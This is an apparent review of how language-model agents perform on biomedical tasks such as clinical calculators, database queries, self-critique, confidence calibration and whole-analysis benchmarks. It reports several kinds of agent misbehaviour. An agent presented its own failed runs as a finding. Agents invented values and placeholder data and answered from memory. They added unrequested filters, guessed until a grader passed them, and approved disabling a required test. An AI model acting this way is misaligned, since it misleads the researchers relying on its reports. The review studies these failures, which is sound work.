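Like faulty written reasoning, a faulty program can still reach the right answer. In one case from Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, a woman weighs 61 kg and has a body mass index of 25.2, which together imply a height of about 156 cm. At that height, the standard formula gives an ideal weight of about 48 kg for a woman and 53 kg for a man. The program used 52.8 kg, so it seems to have applied the male formula. It also used the ideal weight where the rule in the previous example would require the adjusted one.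 Her adjusted weight is also about 53 kg, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the benchmark accepted the program's answer of 40.96.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) proposes marking the formula, the values and the arithmetic separately to catch such cases. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) reports in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this stricter marking.

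### What produces the gain from calculators

Results for newer systems suggest that checked formulas matter more than the ability to run code. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look up the rules for all 55 calculators and write a Python program for each. They tested each program on eight solved examples and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read patient notes and filled in the values. This system got 86.7% of cases right, compared with 69.5% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that answered directly without the programs.

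Removing the programs also removes the contribution of GPT-5.5, the far stronger model that wrote them, so the 17-point difference is not purely an effect of tools. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, with no lookup or repair, the system scored 73.3%, only 3.8 points above the version without tools. Most of the gain therefore depended on looking up the rules and testing the code. The eight solved examples came from the benchmark's training data, so the repairs could also have fitted the programs to the benchmark's rounding and date conventions. The study tested only those 55 calculators.

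A strong model with a general code interpreter may do about as well. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python, which is statistically indistinguishable from their own result.

Of the 146 wrong answers that remained, 80 came from misread inputs and 66 from faulty programs. One misread input affected the HEART score, which doctors use to judge the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model did not infer high cholesterol from the drug, so it counted two risk factors instead of three, and the calculator returned 4 instead of 5. The reference answer is debatable, because doctors also prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal.

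A program that converts steroid doses made a clearer error. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before it searched for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of about 6 mg. It had been through the same tests as the others and gave no warning.

Human-written calculators can contain such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators that come with MedCalc-Bench. In one, a misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged 16 of the 55 calculators because of their version, use or coefficients. Current guidelines have replaced four of those 16, so even a calculator that computes exactly can be out of date.

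Krohn-Grimberghe also tested adding the formula to the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model had access to Python in both conditions, so access to code cannot explain the 30-point gain.

### Choosing a tool and filling it in

Most of these tests make the task easier by specifying which score to calculate. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) points out that in practice clinicians have to collect values from different parts of a patient's record and decide which calculators are appropriate. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a calculator for a described patient. The best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly on 66.0% of 100 questions, while two people averaged 79.5%. The margins of error overlap slightly, and o1 dates from 2024.

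A long list of tools makes the choice harder. The agent in *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) normally receives a shortlist of relevant calculators. When the researchers removed the shortlist and the model had to choose from the full set, its overall score on single-calculator tasks fell by 12.4%. TxAgent, an agent for drug treatment decisions, has the same problem on a larger scale, with 211 tools.

After choosing a tool, the model must fill in its settings. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine open models about 2,000 requests involving 157 imaging and biomedical tools. Depending on the model and how it was configured, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the tool calls contained at least one invented value, typically a file path or a technical setting that the user had not mentioned. When a request left out a required value, the most accurate model made one up 27.6% of the time, and the worst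 did so 62.1% of the time.

In their alternative, ordinary code turns each setting into a multiple-choice question, with options taken from the request and the tool's documentation, and a model picks one without generating any text. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. None of this system's 10,888 calls contained an invented value, and its best version handled 93.9% of requests entirely correctly, compared with 91.3% for the best ordinary agent. It can still choose the wrong option, and in a few cases it filled a missing setting with an unrelated value from the request.

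### Database queries

The most direct test of database access comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*. They assembled 7,040 questions, each paired with a checked query to NCBI, Ensembl or UniProt, three large public collections of gene and protein data. The dataset covers 34 tools with 124 endpoints, which are the individual types of request that the tools accept. (The paper's conclusion counts the endpoints as 124 tools.)

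GPT-5.1 answered the test questions with and without database results, and two people with college-level training in bioinformatics picked the better answer. The answers written with database results won 94.2% of the comparisons when the results came from the reference queries, and 84.5% when a small model trained on BioTool wrote the queries. GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers, so the difference comes from the retrieved information. The paper describes these results as 88.4% and 69% "higher" answer quality, but those figures are the share of wins minus the share of losses.

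The team's method of writing questions favours the database. They showed a language model a query and its result, and asked it to write a question that would require that result. A model can answer many everyday research questions from memory, so the database would probably help less on average in a laboratory.

Models also have to write queries that work. The queries GPT-5.1 wrote returned data only 64.4% of the time overall and 16.6% of the time for NCBI. The overall rate was 89.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 97.8% for the small trained model. The trained model's advantage came partly from practice on the same endpoints. On endpoints absent from its training, it scored 84.1 for how closely the retrieved data matched the reference, barely ahead of the 83.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.1.

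Some bad queries produce an error. When asked about genetic variants in goats, for example, Claude gave the species as "goat", but the Ensembl database expects "capra_hircus" and returned an error. Other bad queries return the wrong data without an error. If a query for related genes omits the species, Ensembl can return results for an organism the user did not ask about.

The small trained model got the goat's name right, but its query still differed from the reference. The question was which pairs of variants show "strong linkage", meaning that animals tend to inherit them together. The reference query measured linkage by $r^2$ with a threshold of 0.5, while the model's query used $D'$ with a threshold of 0.8. These measures can differ sharply when one variant is much rarer than the other, so the queries may return different lists. The question did not specify a measure, and a user who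 saw only the list would not know that the model had chosen one.

### Many tools at once

Two early systems showed large gains from collections of medical tools. Both were compared with GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

*AgentMD*, which first appeared in 2024, used a language model to turn risk scores from PubMed abstracts into more than 2,000 calculators. According to Ahn, it answered 87.7% of questions about risk correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. People checked 100 of the calculators, which passed 91.6% of their tests. Ahn reports that their logic was correct 87.6% of the time. If the sample was representative, around 250 of the 2,000 calculators had logic that was at least partly wrong, often because the program would not run.

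Ferber and colleagues built an agent for cancer treatment that combined calculators, medical images, molecular data and document search. Ahn reports that its answers to 20 fictional cases covered 87.2% of the expected points, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. The agent used the right tool in 56 of 64 required calls. Reviewers divided the answers into 245 parts and judged 223 correct and six potentially harmful. Those six parts could come from the answers for as many as six of the 20 patients. Only 194 of 257 citations supported the text they accompanied, so about one in four would have misled a doctor who relied on it. Fictional cases tend to be tidier than real records, and the comparison cannot show which tools made the difference.

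The broadest recent comparison has a similar limitation, because it changed more than access to tools. In *BioMedArena*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on eight biomedical benchmarks, first without tools and then with a full setup that included them. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 38.3% to 56.4% on a set of very hard biology and chemistry questions. But in the full setup, four copies of the model also worked on each question in parallel, shared their findings and voted on the answer. Only the version without tools used the model's built-in reasoning.

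A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some idea of how much the tools contributed. On the same hard questions, the model scored 20.8% alone, 27.5% with a single round of tool use and 41.6% with the full system. About a third of the total gain came with the first round of tool use, and the rest came from some mixture of further tool use, planning, parallel attempts and voting.

The benefit also varied with the type of question. In one of the benchmarks, tools raised the average score of six models by 0.7 to 9.4 points on three sets of questions about papers, patents and clinical trials, where the models scored at least 75% without tools. The gain was 38 to 52 points on questions about databases, tables and supplementary files, where the models scored between 10% and 25% without tools. Models seem able to recall much of what the literature contains, but not specific table entries.

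Adding tools also makes models slower and more expensive to run. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agent systems were only modestly more accurate than plain models, but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

### When tools add nothing or do harm

Some models in these studies gained little or nothing from the tools. In the tests by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-235B scored 40.5% on a medical exam benchmark without the tools and 40.8% with them. Nemotron-3-Super, an open model from Nvidia, fell from 13.2% to 10.7% on a data analysis benchmark. That drop is about five of the 205 questions and could be chance.

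Weaker models may lose accuracy with code because they write programs that don't run. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues supplied the formulas and values, Mistral-7B got 39.1% of its clinical calculations right in text and 31.4% with code. Nearly a third of its attempts with code produced no valid answer. The margin of error for the difference just includes zero, so the loss is likely but not certain. Mistral-7B is old and small, and this problem is probably minor for current large models.

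Tools can also improve one skill and worsen another. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) tested models on images of operations, with the same instructions whether or not tools were available. With tools, Gemma 3 27B improved on all seven measures. Lingshu-32B's score for detecting surgical instruments rose from 0.4 to 10.1, but its score for locating them fell from 2.4 to zero. These scores are all very low, so neither model would be useful for the task with or without tools.

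Average scores can hide whether tools let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared the individual problems that general-purpose image agents solved with and without tools. On most types of task, a small share of problems, usually a single-digit or low double-digit percentage, could be solved only with tools. In many of the runs where a tool call seemed to contribute to a correct answer, the agent could also solve the problem without it. These agents were not biomedical, and the database results above suggest that tools would be necessary for a much larger share of questions about specific records.

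Even a careful ablation can be hard to interpret. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, points out that a tool often both performs an action and shows the agent what is there. An agent that loses its query tool may also lose its only way to find out which tables exist, so the drop in its score combines both losses. Researchers can separate the two by giving the agent without the tool the same information as text, as Ocampo Osorio and colleagues did with the formulas. In their test, having the formulas mattered far more than being able to run code.

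## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

Self-critique without new evidence seems to improve medical answers little. In one direct test on exam and research questions, it changed accuracy by two points or less and lowered it as often as it raised it. Critique seems more useful when it uses information the first attempt lacked, such as search results or a failed test. A model's confidence can help a reviewer decide which answers to check, but the percentage it gives in its response has been a much weaker guide than the probability it assigned to its answer.

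### When a second look helps

In the simplest self-critique loop, the model answers a question and then receives its answer with an instruction to look for errors. It either approves the answer or writes a new one. It reviews each new answer the same way until it approves one or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Each review can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right before the review, $c$ the share of wrong answers that it puts right and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

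$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,d,$$

so it rises only when $(1-a)c$ exceeds $ad$. Suppose that $c$ is 0.15 and $d$ is 0.02. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the review corrects 60 of the 400 wrong answers and spoils 12 of the right ones, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. If the model gets 900 right, the same review corrects 15 answers and spoils 18, a loss of 0.3 points.

With these rates, the break-even accuracy is $c/(c+d)$, or about 88%. If the rates stayed the same, more rounds would not help a model that starts above this point, because its accuracy would keep falling towards 88%. For review to improve a model that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely. Stronger models may also be better reviewers,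 so self-critique will not necessarily get worse as models improve.

A study that re-prompts only answers already known to be wrong can't measure how often re-prompting spoils right ones. In the formula, $a$ is then zero, so the result can only be a gain or no change. In the example with 900 right answers, such a study would report 15 corrections out of 100 and miss the 18 spoiled answers. Retries after an external grader's verdict have the same advantage, because the grader keeps right answers from being retried. This differs from ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

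### Rereading without new evidence

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested self-correction on every question in three sets, whether the first answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini first answered with chain-of-thought prompting. A second prompt then told the model to act as a critical reviewer of its own reasoning, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this review.

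| Questions | Number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

None of these changes exceeds about 15 questions, and GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA is only two questions, so chance may explain some of the changes.

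The losses on PubMedQA are surprising because the models got nearly 30% of those questions wrong, which left plenty of room to improve. Zhan and colleagues report only net accuracy, but the formula implies that for GPT-4o to gain on MedQA, its review must have been more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On PubMedQA, the ratio must have been below 2.5. The researchers suggest that errors on PubMedQA often come from misreading the evidence, which reviewing the same reasoning does not easily fix.

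GPT-4o approved more than 85% of its answers on first review in every dataset. Since 29% of its PubMedQA answers were wrong, it must have approved at least close to half of those on first review. Later rounds changed little, except that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA rose and fell without lasting improvement.

Both models date from 2024. Newer reasoning models often recheck a draft before they answer, which probably leaves less for a separate review to find. They can still miss their own mistakes, as the research group Epoch AI found when it gave recent models tasks from its own work. In one case from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A biomedical agent could similarly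 report a failed database request as evidence that a gene has no known variants.

Models may also overrate their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a follow-up in which six models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks were not biomedical, but the finding matters for any workflow in which a model chooses between its own draft and a colleague's correction.

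A model that rates its own output highly may be right, so a test for bias needs to compare that output with better work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, models scored summaries from different sources. If GPT-4 gives its own summary 3 points and Claude 2's summary 2 points, it awards itself 60% of the total, but this shows bias only if its summary was not better. More advanced models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

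### Critique with search results, tests or training

A failed test can reveal errors that a model cannot find by rereading its work. For example, GPT-5.5 repaired calculator programs that had failed on solved examples. But tests find only the errors they cover, and these missed the confusion of hydrocortisone with cortisone.

*PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) describes an agent that uses search results to check and revise its query before it writes an answer. Given a question such as whether leukotrienes play a key role in asthma, the model combines terms from PubMed's subject index into a query, runs it and reads the titles and abstracts of the results. For each term, it assesses whether the results cover the concept, whether they are relevant to the question and whether the term duplicates another. It then revises the query and searches again. Once the query is good enough,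 the agent reads the articles in small batches until it judges the evidence sufficient.

The ablation used a version of the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the critique of the query, accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 77.3% to 75.6%, the same as Gemini scored without searching. A simpler system that ran one unrevised search scored only 72.3%, probably because irrelevant articles misled the model. Searching therefore seems to have improved accuracy only when the agent critiqued its query, and then by less than two points.

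The effect on citations was larger. With the critique, 82.6% of answers cited at least one finding that had passed the agent's checks for relevance and coverage, compared with 64.5% without it. The agent's own model made those checks, so these figures do not establish that the citations support the answers. The index terms that PubMed had already assigned to the material provide better evidence. GPT-4o's queries contained 71% of these terms when it worked alone and 85% when it was part of the agent, with almost no increase in wrong terms.

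Critique did not help at every stage. When Zhang and colleagues removed a later step that checks whether each extracted passage addresses the question, accuracy stayed the same. An agent that reflected only after it had searched and answered scored 77.1%, almost as high as PubMed Reasoner's score. The main advantage of criticising the query early was that it reduced the number of model calls. In the comparison with a GPT-4 model, PubMed Reasoner needed about eight calls per question and the other agent needed 13.

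Training may make self-critique more useful even without outside evidence. In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught small models to write a question about a doubtful step, answer it from memory and then revise. Some of the training examples came from exam questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The team told the larger model that its answer was wrong and had it write a reflection and a correction. They kept only reflections that led to the known answer in at least 80% of repeated trials.

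Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.0% on MedQA before training and 75.5% after training on 2,000 examples in which a reflective question and its answer came between each error and its correction. A control model trained on the same examples without the question and answer scored only 57.3%. Training with just the question raised the score to 63.7%, and training with just the answer raised it to 61.8%.

This is the strongest result for self-critique among these experiments. The training data included only failed first attempts, but the tests covered all questions, so the 75.5% accounts for any right answers that became wrong after reflection. However, the full examples also contain more reasoning than the control's, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than self-critique. The benefit also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B gained six points on MedQA and almost nothing on PubMedQA (75.2%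 to 75.3%).

### Critique between agents

Models can write good criticism of other people's work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors read reviews of unpublished papers without knowing who had written them. The editors usually preferred the AI's review to one by a well-paid human expert. This suggests that a lack of skill at criticism does not fully explain why models critique their own work poorly, although the editors' preferences don't prove that the AI's reviews found the most important errors. Agents that review one another are often copies of the same model, so they probably share many blind spots.

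*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of review between such copies. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many cases to miss. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

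Each team had a manager and eight programmers, with each programmer responsible for one part of the program. The researchers compared the team's choice with that of a single agent running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

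Peer review did not reliably close this gap. The team tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. In each version, a programmer could not finish until the reviewer approved. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results more reliable. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any file.

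Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed cases. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. On a second programming task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

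A lower catch rate in this experiment also partly reflects a choice to save money, so it does not directly measure how many errors reviewers missed. The problem of divided work would still apply to data analysis. In the colitis example, a reviewer who saw only the statistical code would have no reason to object, because the error is a mismatch between the gene table and the label sheet.

Agreement among agents can also weaken a check. In a software task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), one teammate asked the model to approve disabling a required test. The approval rate roughly doubled when other teammates supported the request, but changed little further as the team grew. Some models, including OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon, never approved. In the same benchmark, models became worse at spotting misconduct when they had more teammates' work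 to review.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

If a model's confidence showed which of its answers were doubtful, people could concentrate on those. One simple way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to read the token probability, the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, such as the letter B.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,522 US medical licensing questions, using nine models from 2024 or earlier. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

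The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. They typically gave figures between 90 and 100 for right and wrong answers alike, and the AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to about 0.7 for GPT-4o. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in all nine models, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87, and GPT-4o again scored highest.

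The table compares the measures on a batch of 1,000 GPT-4o answers, of which about 890 would be right. It applies the study's best cut-off for each measure and assumes that a person checks every answer scoring below it.

| Measure | Answers to check | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 384 | 81 | 29 |
| Token probability | 283 | 96 | 14 |

Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions, so both measures would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

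Newer models state their confidence more accurately on average. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. They sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

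where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. By specialty, the gap ranged from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine, although estimates from 100 questions are rough.

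Good calibration alone is not enough for a reviewer to know which answers to check. Boie and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so their results do not show whether newer models are any better at separating right from wrong medical answers.

Token probabilities also have practical limits. They were not available for Claude or Gemini when Bentegeac's team ran the study, and they work best when the answer is a single letter. An agent's report on a gene-expression dataset contains thousands of tokens, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased a sentence differently.

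For multiple-choice questions, token probabilities could also be used to choose which answers to send back for self-critique. At the earlier rates of $c = 0.15$ and $d = 0.02$, reviewing all 1,000 of GPT-4o's answers would reduce the number of right answers by about one. Reviewing only the 283 with low token probabilities would increase it by about 11. This calculation assumes that review works equally well on low- and high-probability answers, but the model may well find the low-probability ones hardest to correct.

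## Benchmarks of whole biomedical analyses

Agents now answer most well-defined questions about a biological dataset correctly. But when they have to carry out a published study's whole analysis, the best agents reproduce only about half of its results, and scores drop further when they also have to choose the method. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so scoring accounts for part of these differences.

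### Single questions about a dataset

In BixBench, published in 2025, an agent receives the files from a real analysis and answers questions about them. One question is what percentage of the genes that change activity in one strain of an organism also change in another. The agent has to write and run code to calculate this, and a language model then compares its answer with an expert's.

Scores on BixBench rose quickly. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 on its own answered 22.9% of the open questions correctly, compared with 33% to 34% for two specialised agents and 48.8% for their own system, Deep Research. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.5% for GPT-5.5.

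These figures are not strictly comparable, because BixBench allows three answer formats. Deep Research scored 48.8% when it had to state its own answer. When a second model matched those answers to multiple-choice options, the score rose to 55.1% with "insufficient information" as an option and 64.4% without it, so the format alone changed the score by almost 16 points. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which format it used, and mirrorphysics, in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, complains that this is often unclear. Still, the format cannot explain all of the rise from 23% to 80%.

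### Complete published studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on complete studies instead of single questions. It uses 20 published papers and gives the agent each paper's research objective, raw data and a description of its methods. The agent has up to 24 hours to produce between 4 and 14 outputs, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two groups. In one task, the agent receives sequencing data from normal worms and from worms that lack the gene *tcer-1*. It has to analyse two kinds of RNA separately and then combine the results to find genes whose regulation changed.

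A program compares each of the 138 outputs with the published version. For a typical table of numbers, the score is

$$\text{score} = F_{\text{rows}} \times F_{\text{columns}} \times \rho_c.$$

The two $F$ terms measure how well the row and column names match, and they fall if the agent's table omits genes or includes extra ones. The last term compares the published numbers $x$ with the agent's numbers $y$:

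$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $s_{xy}$ is their covariance, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means. Ordinary correlation ignores differences in scale, but this measure does not. If the agent's numbers follow the published pattern perfectly but are all twice as large, $\rho_c$ is below 1.

An output passes if it scores at least 0.80. This rule is demanding because the terms multiply. Three terms of 0.92 each give 0.78, which fails. Koch and colleagues based the threshold on 25 outputs that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the original biological meaning. Outputs rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, so some of them probably scored lower and would fail.

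A model's overall score is the share of its outputs that pass in each task, averaged over the 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, and three others scored 0.46 or 0.47. Newer models score only slightly higher. On the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502. One task can move the average by up to 0.05, so the 0.04 gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from a single task.

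Agents had the most trouble with large datasets. Averaged over the original 13 models, scores were 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets lengthen the work and give early errors more time to accumulate. Memory and time limits may also matter, since every agent had the same 128 GB of memory and 24 hours.

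Scores also varied with depth, the number of analysis steps between the raw data and an output. A table of read counts per gene has depth one, a comparison of two groups based on those counts has depth two, and a list of the biological pathways behind the differences has depth three.

| Depth | Number of outputs | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56 | 0.30 |
| Two | 44 | 0.44 |
| Three or more | 38 | 0.24 |

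The team had GPT-5.5 read the record of each run to find out why runs failed. The lowest-scoring runs were about twice as likely as runs overall to stop early or to keep retrying the same failing command. They also more often contained made-up or placeholder values. GPT-5.5 had access to the scores while it labelled the runs, so the scores may have influenced which problems it looked for.

Most of these failures would be easy to notice, because an output is missing or the same error repeats in the log. The made-up values are more dangerous, because a table of them can have the right columns and look complete.

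### Analyses divided into steps

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents in a way that is closer to how scientists often work with them, where a person requests one piece of analysis, looks at the result and then requests the next. Its 97 tasks contain 662 subtasks, many of which build on earlier ones. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a single session, so its earlier files and reasoning remain available.

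One task concerns a rare type of kidney cell that has a protein called VCAM1. The agent first compares these cells with their ordinary neighbours and lists the 15 genes with the largest increases in activity and the 15 with the largest decreases. The instructions specify which genes to test, the minimum difference and the correction for multiple testing. In a later subtask, the agent determines whether four named genes become more or less active as cells change into this type, then checks whether the DNA around those genes becomes more or less accessible.

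Unlike BixBench3, OmicsBench gives partial credit. If subtask $v$ has $k_v$ graded parts, each with a score $g_i$ between 0 and 1, the scores for the subtask and for a task with $N$ subtasks are

$$s_v = \frac{1}{k_v}\sum_{i=1}^{k_v} g_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} s_v.$$

The graders also allow for differences that don't matter. For example, they accept PD-L1 and B7-H1 as names for the gene CD274, and they ignore the order of terms in a list of enriched pathways.

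Shaked and Nagisetty tested 12 models, whose average scores ranged from 0.43 (Grok 4.3) to 0.57 (Claude Opus 5). Many answers were partly right, such as a gene list with some of the expected genes and many unexpected ones, so the average score is not the share of correct answers. On subtasks without a fixed list of options, only 15% to 24% of first attempts scored at least 0.7, depending on the model and harness.

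The three runs of each task gave similar scores, so running an analysis again would often not reveal that the first result was poor.

### Substituted filters and answers from memory

For a sample of 150 subtasks, Shaked and Nagisetty had Claude Opus 5 describe how each failed answer differed from the expected one. A program then grouped similar descriptions, which produced 12 types of failure in five families. The table shows their shares of the grouped failures. The ranges cover all the models except Grok 4.3.

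| Family | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much in the answer | 37–55% | The agent submits every gene that passes a threshold when the task asks for a short list |
| The agent's own criterion | 22–34% | It adds cut-offs that the instructions do not mention |
| A different procedure | 10–16% | It uses p-values without correcting for multiple testing |
| Memory in place of data | 3–15% | It adds well-known marker genes that the data do not support |
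| Too little in the answer | 4–12% | It filters two datasets so strictly that almost no gene remains in both |

Substituted filters are hard to notice because they often look like good practice. In the colitis example, a researcher might ask for every gene that passes a corrected 5% threshold. If the agent also requires activity to at least double, it will drop genes with smaller but real changes. Nothing in the shorter list will show that the agent added a rule, so a reader would have to compare the code with the request to find it.

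Answers written from memory can look even more convincing, because they match the textbooks. In half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures, the agent wrote the answer without opening the data, compared with at most 7% for every other model. Such an answer may be true of kidney cells in general but wrong about the cells in the dataset being analyzed.

The percentages are rough. The 12 types cover only 42% of the failed answers, and nobody compared Opus 5's descriptions with human judgements. Unclear questions may also have caused some failures. For one type, the expected number of genes is described as coming from a corrected test, with no mention of the agent being told to apply the correction.

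### Retries after external feedback

OmicsBench also has a retry mode, which allows up to three attempts. If an answer scores below 0.7, the agent receives a message that it fell short and should review its approach, but no explanation of what is wrong. With retries, Opus 5's score rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and the other models gained similar amounts. The first retry helped more than the second. Even after three attempts, only 22% to 34% of subtasks reached 0.7, again excluding those with a fixed list of options.

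This gain is larger than agents usually get from rereading their own work, but part of it comes from the design. As in other setups where a grader triggers retries, answers that already pass are not retried. The harness also keeps the best attempt, so a subtask's score can never fall.

The feedback also lets agents search for an answer that passes. On multiple-choice subtasks, they tended to guess one option after another. Shaked and Nagisetty note that agents could do the same less obviously elsewhere, for example by loosening a threshold until a gene list passes. They therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on how much feedback helps agents correct their analysis. They propose measuring the real effect by comparing these retries with retries without feedback.

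In real research, scientists can do the grader's job by looking at an intermediate table, and they can also explain what seems wrong, which may help more. But they can miss errors or reject a correct result because it is surprising, and OmicsBench does not measure the effect of either mistake.

### Why some benchmarks give much higher scores

The case that agents are already reliable rests on tasks with a clear question and one certain answer. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, 2026) presents CompBioBench, a set of 100 such tasks. Some use synthetic data, and others use real datasets in which the researchers scrambled or removed the descriptive labels. The researchers know the answers because they know what they changed. The tasks still require several steps, custom code and outside databases, according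 to Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard*.

According to *864-CompBioBench*, Paper Talk's podcast summary of the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored above 80% when run in their makers' coding harnesses, but the agents remained somewhat brittle on the hardest tasks.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 129 problems, each of which gives the agent messy simulated data and a quantity to estimate, but no method. The agent has to notice flaws in the data, such as mislabelled samples, and adjust its analysis for them. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, and a version that uses more computation solved 31.5%. Vellum, an AI software company, reports a later score of 37.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

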